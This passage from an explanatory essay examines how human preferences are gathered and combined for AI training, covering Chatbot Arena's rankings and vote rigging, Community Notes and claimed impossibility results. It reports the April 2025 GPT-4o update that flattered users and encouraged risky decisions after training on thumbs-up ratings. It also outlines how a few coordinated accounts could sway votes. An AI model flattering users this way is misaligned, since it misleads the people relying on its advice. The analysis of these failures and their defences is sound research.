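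No such method can establish whether a majority is real if corrupted labels could have created it. Suppose 54% of labels favour A and an attacker may have supplied 10% of all labels. A's share of the honest labels could be anywhere from 49% to 60%. Labels on other prompts may help if the reward model generalises well, but they can also mislead the model if the attacker has corrupted them too. Because these methods don't change anyone's incentives, they help little if most annotators exaggerate a bit.

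### Do annotators really do this?

There is little evidence that paid annotators misreport strategically. Kleine Buening and colleagues present it as a possibility, and their results are entirely theoretical. An and Du argue that annotators who understand the aggregation rule can have a reason to misreport, but describe no observed case. People have manipulated online votes on AI models, but anyone could take part in those votes.

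There is better evidence that labels are wrong for other reasons. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI had suggested and showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. Offering bonuses to the best performers made no meaningful difference. A median rule wouldn't remove this incentive to misreport, because the annotators gain an easier job rather than a different model.

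Other annotators may not have a stable preference to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two datasets leaned in particular directions, so they didn't simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences for the opposite ones. Reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change on standard measures of quality.

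Most paid annotators probably have little reason to lie strategically. They may never use the model, they don't know how the developer will combine the labels, and one person among thousands has hardly any influence. The incentive to lie is stronger in a small pool, where each person has more influence. The 28 busiest annotators in the HH-RLHF data supplied an average of at least 1.8% of the labels each. The incentive is stronger still if a developer tells the public that its votes will decide how a chatbot discusses abortion or immigration.

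Existing datasets can't settle the question, because someone who lies consistently looks just like someone who honestly holds that view. A developer could instead tell half of a group of annotators that their answers will shape a model used by millions, and the other half that their answers are only for practice. If each person made one comparison on a disputed prompt, the developer would need about 1,600 people in each half to detect a five-percentage-point difference. A difference might also mean that people answer more carefully when they think their answers matter, so the developer would have to repeat some questions to check whether consistency had changed too.

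## Votes from the open public: Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o and Community Notes

Most paid annotators have little reason to lie about which response they prefer. Voters may have more reason to lie when anyone can take part and companies or political campaigns care about the result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote, ChatGPT collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users, and Community Notes lets X users decide which corrections appear under posts. These systems collect judgements from far more people than any vendor could recruit, but with little control over who votes.

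### From votes to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a student project at Berkeley. The company that runs it later called itself LMArena, then renamed itself Arena in January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, says in *$100M in eight months* that Arena had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026. The title refers to annualised revenue from evaluation services, which Arena sells to businesses, including some of the developers it ranks.

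A visitor to Chatbot Arena enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, and lets people vote as often as they like. It fits a Bradley–Terry model that gives a score to each chatbot rather than each response, and counts a tie as half a win for each side. On the published scale, a chatbot 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and one 10 points ahead about 51%.

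Some models appear in many more contests than others. A comparison of ranking systems reported by the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and that a new model could look stronger than it was. In July 2025 LMArena began giving less weight to contests between models that meet often, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). This corrects for uneven exposure but can't replace missing votes, so it makes the scores less certain.

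Since November 2025, Arena has shown this uncertainty as a range of ranks. Suppose three models have scores of 1500 ± 6, 1492 ± 5 and 1485 ± 4. Arena lists the second model as second, but reports that its true rank could be anywhere from first to third because its interval overlaps both others. Most headlines still report only the single rank.

### First place by two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranked first. Checking every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

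| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

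In the Chatbot Arena data, the two leading models were both versions of GPT-4. In the two decisive votes, one version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on a Bradley–Terry score. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, a loss lowers its score with a weight of 0.95 and a win raises it with a weight of only 0.05, so one loss cancels about 19 wins against such opponents.

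These figures describe the worst case, in which someone chooses which votes to remove. Losing two random votes would almost never matter. The basketball result also suggests that the problem comes from close contests rather than anything specific to chatbots. MT-bench was much more robust. It used expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions, but it also compared only six models, so its leaders may have been further apart. In practice, a narrow lead at the top of a leaderboard is close to a tie.

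Careless voting has a broader effect. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places in the rankings.

Deleting votes like the two upsets, which an AI judge labelled atypical, could discard genuine preferences. They may have been misclicks, but a user may also have preferred the weaker model's answer, perhaps because it was shorter. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, which would reduce the influence of doubtful votes without anyone having to decide which opinions are reasonable.

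### Private tests and public scores

Developers can influence the results of a public vote without voting themselves. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million contests involving 243 models. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model under code names before publishing one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

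Picking the best of several noisy scores overstates the winner's quality. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it publishes a score. With 1,000 votes, a model's score has a typical error of about 11 points if its opponents are about as strong as it is and nobody declares a tie. The best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high by luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

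Arena disputed much of the paper, replying that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error and that its rules had allowed any developer to test unreleased models since March 2024. It estimated that 50 private tests gave an advantage of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes arrived. That estimate is plausible if the advantage comes only from luck, since the calculation above gives about 14 points. The paper's simulations are less helpful. The simulated gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 from 20 variants in another, and Arena objected that the spread between the simulated models was arbitrary.

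But developers also learn from private testing which style Arena's voters like, and new votes from the same kind of people won't remove that advantage. Arena says that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true if its voters want what other users want. If the voters prefer confident, heavily formatted answers, developers will learn to produce those. Willison, a software developer and blogger, complained that Arena, in its first public response, skipped over the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best.

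Access to the votes and prompts also matters. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 30% between them. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena's prompts helps a model with similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how many human votes the model would win.

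Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and strictly limiting private tests. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, does neither. Developers may still test several versions if Arena has capacity, and they receive the results privately. If a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. These measures address lucky scores and undisclosed removals, but the public still can't see how many versions scored lower than the one released.

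### Rigged votes

Someone could also vote dishonestly to promote a model. Arena hides the models' names to prevent this, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could identify which model had written a reply more than 95% of the time. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that only hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank in simulations using about 1.7 million past votes.

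Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on defences. Arena already had some, including bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote and detection of malicious users. The team also proposed logins and tests that distinguish people from bots. They report that the defences make an attack substantially more expensive. Arena also filters its data before fitting the scores, and in July 2025 it tightened two of these filters. One limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. The other excludes conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its name, which affected fewer than 4% of votes.

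Most of these defences don't depend on which model a voter prefers. But a login requirement may put off people who don't want an account, and limits on repeated prompts reduce the influence of ordinary questions that many people ask. Detecting malicious users by unusual voting patterns is riskier, because someone who consistently prefers an unpopular model can look like someone paid to promote it.

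### How user approval made GPT-4o flatter people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon shared examples of it praising terrible ideas and encouraging risky decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

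OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI thought each change was beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

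An invented example shows how a small change in weights can have such a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 unit higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 units higher. If user ratings get 20% of the weight, the candid answer's combined score is 0.4 higher. If they get 40%, the flattering answer's is 0.2 higher. Using the training formula from earlier, with β = 10 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, this change in weight raises the share of flattering answers from 2% to 88%. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

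The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured approval in the same way as the new training signal, so a flattering model would tend to do well on both.

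This did not require anyone to manipulate the feedback. A user who is told that her business plan is brilliant may sincerely press thumbs-up, then regret following the advice six months later. Stanford's textbook calls the general difficulty the inversion problem, because a system has to work backwards from behaviour to what people want. Its example is a smart pantry that infers from someone's repeated choice of crisps that they want more, when they would rather eat healthily. More votes would only have made OpenAI more certain of what users liked in the moment.

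OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when other test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early. These changes allow judgement to overrule a popular result, which was sensible in this case, but also give OpenAI more control over when users' votes count.

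Flattery remained a problem after the rollback. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants also rated flattering answers as better, so a developer training on approval would still have an incentive to produce them. In March 2026, Arena reported testing more than 80 models for a related weakness, accepting questions based on nonsensical premises. The share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. Accepting a nonsensical question isn't the same as praising a bad plan, but the range suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce how readily a model goes along with its user.

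### Support from people who usually disagree

Community Notes uses a different rule from a simple count of approvals. Volunteers on X write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. The system then tries to separate a note's quality from its appeal to one political side. In the version that Stanford's chapter describes, with slightly simpler notation, the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ is

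$$r_{un}=\mu+a_u+b_n+p_u q_n+\varepsilon_{un}$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $a_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $b_n$ is how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms. The number $p_u$ describes the rater's viewpoint and $q_n$ describes the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they don't. The last term is noise. X shows a note only if $b_n$ is high enough, and its published documentation has used a threshold of 0.40.

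The system learns viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right. A film website learns in much the same way that people who like one horror film tend to like others. Two raters who often disagree about political notes usually end up with opposite viewpoint numbers.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.3, everyone is equally generous, and a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful.

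| Note | Larger side finds it helpful | Smaller side finds it helpful | All raters | Helpfulness term $b_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.30 |
| B | 80% | 75% | 79% | 0.48 |

Note A has more support overall, but only note B passes. For A, the model fits two average ratings, $0.3+b+q=1$ for the larger side and $0.3+b-q=0.2$ for the smaller one, which gives $b=0.3$ and $q=0.4$. The slant term $q$ therefore accounts for much of A's support. In general, $b_n$ is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the baseline, so a thousand more supporters from the larger side would not change A's score.

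Support from one side also isn't enough for a note to pass when the other side hasn't rated it. If only the larger side rates A, many combinations of helpfulness and slant fit the data equally well. The algorithm penalises large values of both, but its penalty on the helpfulness term, $b_n$, is five times as strong as its penalty on slant. It therefore attributes most of the support to slant, and $b_n$ is only about 0.12.

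Stanford's chapter compares the Community Notes rule to finding a Condorcet winner, but the comparison is loose, because one large camp can produce a Condorcet winner on its own. The rule is closer to the group-based score that Polis uses, except that it takes a midpoint between viewpoints instead of multiplying support across groups.

### Accurate notes, often late or missing

The few studies of published notes suggest that they are usually accurate. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, checked 205 notes and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. These notes were all about COVID-19 vaccines, where good evidence was often available, so notes on political disputes may be less reliable.

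The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined proposed notes up to March 2025 and found that X had left more than 90% of them unpublished. Many of these probably should not have been published, since people also submit duplicates, arguments and notes on posts that need no correction. But *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X was not showing the note to all users on 209 of them (74%).

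Delay further limits the benefit. The same institute found that notes took about two weeks on average to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A few very slow notes can raise the average considerably, but even a delay of a few hours can be too long for a post that spreads mostly on its first day.

Requiring agreement across viewpoints partly explains both the high accuracy and the missing notes. It filters out bad notes, but also true ones that one side doesn't want to hear. X could publish more notes by lowering the threshold, at the risk of more mistakes and more one-sided notes.

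The rule resists crude campaigns well, because extra votes from one side have little effect. A campaign whose accounts have the smaller side's viewpoint is more dangerous. In the example, six such accounts could block note B by rating it unhelpful, which would reduce that side's support from 75% to 58%. Seven could get note A published by rating it helpful. Either group would be less than 7% of all raters. The attackers would first have to spend time rating many other notes in a way that gave their accounts the smaller side's viewpoint.

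*Community Notes Are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simulations, in which 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes that they targeted. Even without an attack, the algorithm withheld many helpful notes, especially when raters were polarised. Because the raters were simulated, the study shows that such an attack is possible but not how often people attempt it on X.

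### Filtering feedback from ordinary users

Chatbot companies could filter the preferences they collect in a different way. When ChatGPT shows a user two responses and asks which is better, the user knows more about her own question than a hired annotator would, but has no particular reason to answer carefully. The company can't easily insert a trap question, because the user chooses the prompts. *Users as Annotators* proposes generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more than half the time, and careless users about half the time.

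If people who pay full attention prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, user $j$ prefers it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta_j\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $\eta_j$ is her attentiveness, from 0 for random clicks to 1 for full attention. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then uses each person's record to estimate her own. With $\mu$ = 0.74, someone with an attentiveness of 0.98 chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, and someone with 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. After 50 choices, each person's observed rate has a typical error of about seven percentage points, so the method can separate most of these users but will misjudge some.

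In the main experiments, 400 simulated users gave 50 labels each. The method kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on their choices. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat the original model's.

| Prompts | Simulated users | All labels | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mostly very attentive, some careless | 63% | 67% |
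| UltraFeedback | Wide range of attentiveness | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mostly very attentive, some careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Wide range of attentiveness | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in every case, though hardly at all in the last. It stopped helping when the two responses came from equally good models, because attentive and careless users then made the same choices on average. A very large difference in quality made careless users easy to spot, but made the examples less useful for training the model.

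The simulated users got their preferences from one reward model, so none of them could sincerely disagree with the others. With real users, the method could mistake dissent for random clicking, as the reliability scores described earlier can. A careful reader who likes the weaker model's plain style, and so chooses its responses at least half the time, would be among the first users it removed.

*Users as Annotators* acknowledges that the main version of its method assumes the same $\mu$ for everyone, and suggests grouping users or taking their prompts into account when that assumption is false. Grouping could protect users who prefer a plain style if there are enough of them, but a person with a rare preference may still end up in the wrong group. The method would also have done little about the flattery in GPT-4o, because if the stronger model is also the more flattering one, users who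 read carefully and enjoy the praise will be indistinguishable from good annotators.

### Protecting an open vote

An open vote can resist some manipulation without excluding honest dissenters, as long as its rules apply to accounts rather than opinions. The simplest such rule limits how much each person can contribute. If nobody could cast more than 20 votes a month involving the same model, an attacker who needed 300 votes in a month would need 15 accounts instead of one. An enthusiast for an unpopular model could still cast 20 votes, like everyone else. But the limit works only if creating accounts is hard, and strict identity checks would exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

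Votes are much harder to protect when the attackers are real people with one account each. A thousand fans who vote for a chatbot because its maker asked them to may look the same in the data as a thousand people who independently prefer it, so a rule that removes unusual voting patterns will affect both groups. Community Notes accepts some of this risk. X's documentation says it excludes raters whose past ratings too often disagreed with the eventual result. This can stop saboteurs, but other people who often disagree with the outcome may also lose their influence over later ones.

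A developer could instead leave the open vote alone and check its result against a smaller recruited panel. With 1,000 randomly drawn people, a result near 50% has a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points. If 60% of open voters prefer a model but only 50% of the panel does, the developer has good reason to investigate before training on the votes. This check doesn't require deciding which individual voters were dishonest. The panel would need to judge the same prompts. To detect flattery, the developer should also include some panelists who didn't write the prompt, or ask users again after they have tried the advice. The open count would still include votes from sincere groups too small to show up in the panel, but the developer would have to decide what to do when the panel and the open vote disagree.

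## The claimed trilemma of representation, tractability and robustness

Open votes reach more people but allow less control over who takes part. Most ways of combining judgements involve a similar trade-off, and it isn't obvious whether a better method could avoid it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim in *Position*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, that no method can.

### Three conditions and an exponential bound

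Sahoo and colleagues call the conflict the "Alignment Trilemma". They argue that no RLHF system can meet three conditions at once:

- Representativeness: the system estimates the average value that people place on an outcome with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.
- Tractability: the labels and computation it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- Robustness: within a tolerance $\delta$, it withstands poisoned labels, differences between training and use, and drift over time.

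The three properties in the trilemma correspond loosely to inclusivity, learnability and robustness. The main quantitative claim is that a system for a global population with $\varepsilon \le 0.01$ and $\delta \le 0.001$ needs at least on the order of $2^d$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions that describe a context. Each extra dimension would then double the work. The paper concludes that current systems stay tractable by giving up representativeness. It estimates that they use 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar annotators, and that true global representation would require 10 million to 100 million samples.

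The paper asserts the bound in its abstract and introduction but never derives it. Its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches" that may overstate the costs. It also says the framework doesn't yet specify how much representativeness or robustness is enough, although the abstract sets thresholds for both. Yet the researchers answered on the conference's checklist that every theoretical result came with a complete and correct proof. Neither a proof nor a published reply seems to have appeared since.

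Other work uses the same name for a different claim. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, credits Gaikwad with proving that strong optimisation, faithful capture of values and robust generalisation are incompatible. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses those three goals as a checklist for engineers. It says that this is not an impossibility result and that a method can improve all three in a particular setting. Neither paper supplies the missing derivation.

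### Checking the definitions and the numbers

A system can satisfy the representativeness condition while ignoring a minority. Suppose 90% of people value a response at 1 and the other 10% value it at 0. A system that estimates the average as 0.9 makes no error, and can still give everyone that response every time. It could even misjudge a small group's values completely, since a mistake about 1% of the population moves the average by at most 0.01. Sahoo and colleagues also recommend that developers disclose $\varepsilon$ for each demographic group. That would detect the neglect, but the claimed theorem uses a different condition.

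The sample sizes don't fit the definition either. Estimating one average on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.01 takes about 9,600 randomly chosen people for 95% confidence and 27,000 for 99.9%, however large the population. Ten million people would be enough to estimate the average for each of a thousand groups, so the paper's figure would make more sense with a group-based definition. The paper also puts the error of current systems at about 0.3 with about 1,000 samples, but a random sample of that size would have a typical error of at most 0.016. The rest would have to come from asking the wrong people, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that.

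The robustness condition combines three problems that need separate treatment, because a single tolerance can't describe them all. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the labels can move an average on this scale by at most 0.001, so resisting that attack takes no extra computation. If the prompts in use can differ from the training prompts without limit, no amount of computation is enough. If people's values drift, the developer needs fresh labels.

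If people's values in one context were unrelated to their values in any other, the number of labels a developer needs could grow exponentially with the number of features. With 53 yes-or-no features, there are about $10^{16}$ possible contexts, and each would need its own labels. But reward models exist to generalise across contexts. If values are weighted sums of the 53 features, the one-comparison method of Ge and colleagues would need about 17,000 annotators to estimate the average weights with a typical error of 0.1. Anyone proving a lower bound for RLHF would therefore have to state what structure they assume people's preferences can have.

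The paper elsewhere estimates that the joint guarantee takes between $10^{16}$ and $10^{51}$ operations, but gives no source for either figure. The upper figure is far beyond any computer, while one modern AI chip, which does roughly $10^{15}$ simple operations a second, would reach the lower figure in about ten seconds.

Sahoo and colleagues also use the trilemma to explain preference collapse, sycophancy and bias against minorities. Unrepresentative annotators explain some of the bias, but a more representative sample would not have solved preference collapse or sycophancy. Preference collapse can happen even when the reward model represents everyone perfectly, and GPT-4o became more sycophantic after OpenAI started training on ratings from its users, a far larger group than any annotator pool.

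### What a theorem would have to show

A real theorem would need to define inclusivity so that a system that neglects a group doesn't count as inclusive. For example, the definition could require that every group above a certain size get at least half the value it would get from a policy made for it alone. The theorem would also have to state what share of the annotators an attacker controls and what the attacker can see and change. It would then need a lower bound on the labels or computation required by any possible procedure, including those not yet invented.

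Inclusivity and robustness can conflict even with unlimited labels and computation. Suppose a developer wants to protect every sincere group that makes up 2% of annotators, and also wants a campaign with 2% of the accounts to have no effect. Fake accounts can give the same labels as sincere dissenters, so a procedure that uses only the labels must treat the two alike. It will either fail to protect the sincere group or let the campaign influence the result. Telling them apart requires information from outside the labels, such as identity checks or random recruitment.

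This conflict is between two demands, whereas any two demands in a trilemma are normally compatible. Nobody seems to have established a three-way conflict. That would require a proof that two guarantees which are compatible in principle, perhaps protecting groups of 5% and resisting attackers who control 1%, take an infeasible number of labels or operations to meet together.

### Proven limits on one or two demands

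*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines inclusivity in a way that does detect neglected groups. For each response, it divides how often a policy gives that response by the share of people who rank it first. Perfect proportionality means this ratio is at least 1 for every response. The paper proves that no method learning only from pairwise win rates can guarantee a ratio above $2/M$ in every population, where $M$ is the number of responses.

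The proof uses a population where every comparison splits 50–50. Half the people rank response A first and the other half rank it last, with the remaining first places spread evenly over the other responses. The win rates don't distinguish A from the rest, so the safest policy gives each response equally often. With ten responses, A appears 10% of the time although 50% of people rank it first, so the ratio of the two shares is 0.2. With 100 responses, the ratio is 0.02. More labels of the same kind don't help, though collecting two answers from each person might.

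Shirali and colleagues extend the known result that comparisons alone can't always reveal which response has the highest average value. Earlier proofs assumed particular models of how people choose, but their result holds for any continuous model with at least two responses and two types of user, as long as the developer knows nothing about who gave which label. One of their proofs uses a robust version of Arrow's theorem.

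Another result holds even when the developer knows everyone's preferences exactly. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) considers a chatbot that offers $k$ responses and lets the user pick one. It measures how often users will find one of them at least as good as a given alternative, whatever that alternative is. For some populations, no policy can guarantee more than $k/(k+1)$, which is 50% for one response, 80% for four and 90% for nine. The simplest case is a population in which each of $k+1$ responses is equally likely to be a person's favourite, so whichever response is left out is the favourite of $1/(k+1)$ of people. The paper calls this robust alignment, meaning robustness to a better alternative rather than to an attacker. Four responses can meet the 80% standard while including nothing that suits a particular fifth of the public.

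Learnability also has general limits. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) defines an "alignment dimension" for a set of possible reward functions. Roughly, it is the largest number of response pairs for which the set contains a reward function for every possible pattern of preferences. If the true pattern was chosen by coin tosses, labels on some of these pairs give no information about the others, so a learner can only guess on pairs it hasn't seen. The paper proves that no learner can succeed if this dimension is infinite. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats feedback as a channel with limited capacity, in which people compress their values into judgements and then their judgements into labels. A single comparison carries at most one bit, so telling apart a million possible sets of values takes at least 20 comparisons, whatever the training method.

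Errors in the labels can make the problem harder. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is systematically biased in some contexts. The proof constructs two environments whose rewards differ only in those contexts, and bounds how well any learner can do with a limited number of comparisons, even one that chooses its questions as it goes. A learner that knows which contexts are affected can concentrate its questions there, whereas random questions would rarely reach them if they made up only 1% of all contexts. This result covers every learner and specifies the source of error, but it concerns a single true reward rather than people who disagree.

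### How much communication agreement takes

The most general of these bounds comes from *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), an earlier version of which appeared nine months before the trilemma paper. Nayebi models alignment as a conversation among $N$ agents, some human and some AI, about $M$ objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1, and the agents begin with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, with high probability, every pair of agents agrees on the expected score of every objective to within $\varepsilon$.

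Nayebi proves that some cases require at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication, whatever protocol the agents use and however much computing power they have. Twice as many objectives means twice as many bits, and twice as many agents means four times as many. This is a true lower bound over all procedures, but it isn't exponential in the number of agents or objectives. It becomes enormous only if the list of objectives does, for example because every state of the world needs its own.

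Two stronger bounds cover narrower classes of protocol. In the table, $D$ is the number of possible states and $\nu$, between 0 and 1, is how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed, at least on the order of |
|---|---|
| All | $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Those that leave agents no further apart than they began | $MN^2(\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
| Those with small updates per bit and a particular route to shared beliefs | $MN^2(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ |

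The second bound barely improves on the first, because $\nu$ is at most 1. The third can be exponential, since 53 yes-or-no features already give about $10^{16}$ states. It assumes that each bit changes the agents' beliefs only modestly, which seems realistic. It also assumes that the agents reach a common starting point in one specified way, and another way might take fewer resources.

Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement, after on the order of $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. For ten agents, one objective, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.1, the second term alone is 100 billion, while the bound for all protocols is about 330 bits. Both figures ignore constants, but the gap leaves a lot of room for better algorithms or stronger bounds.

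For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi gives an example in which one algorithm could take up to far more steps than there are atoms in the universe to bring two agents to agreement. This is an upper bound for that algorithm, so it doesn't prove that agreement must take so long. Nayebi also gives a lower bound for protocols in which agents learn about each other by sampling. If two agents differ only about something that happens once in a million cases, they need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi concludes that developers should agree on a short list of objectives and concentrate their checks on situations where a mistake would be dangerous.

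These results come closer than the trilemma paper to a theorem about inclusivity and tractability. Every pair of agents must agree, so ignoring a minority can't satisfy the condition. But the agents reach agreement by changing their beliefs until their estimates match, and many disagreements about chatbots would persist after any amount of discussion. The model also has no attacker. Nayebi points out that misreporting could only make agreement harder, so the lower bounds still hold, but they don't show how much harder robustness would make it.

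### The conflict among the open problems

An and Du's February 2026 review of differentiable social choice lists 18 open problems, six each on auctions, learned voting rules and AI alignment. None of them is about whether inclusivity, learnability and robustness can all be achieved together. Four of the alignment problems relate most directly to the conflict between these goals.

| Problem | What it asks | Main demands involved |
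|---|---|---|
| 14 | How to protect minority values without unstable personalisation or targeted manipulation of a group's model | Inclusivity, robustness |
| 15 | Which kinds of feedback carry enough information to identify a good collective outcome when people differ | Inclusivity, learnability |
| 16 | How to design incentives, sampling and aggregation together so that annotators and users can't steer a model towards harmful or partisan behaviour | Robustness, learnability |
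| 18 | How to combine welfare goals with hard safety limits, openly and without depending on exact assumptions | Inclusivity, robustness |

Researchers have partly answered Problem 15 by showing what a second comparison, a repeated question or an option to abstain can reveal. Problem 14 is close to the case of the real and fake 2%. No change to the training method can resolve that case without outside information about who the annotators are.

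Solutions to two of the voting problems would form parts of a future theorem about the three-way conflict. Problem 10 is to define attackers in terms that suit elections, such as the size of a coalition and what its members know, instead of as arbitrary changes to the data. Problem 8 is to make a rule keep its properties when the electorate changes, which would separate distribution shift from deliberate attack. An and Du list these as separate questions, but the theorem would have to answer both for the same system and give the number of labels that system needs.
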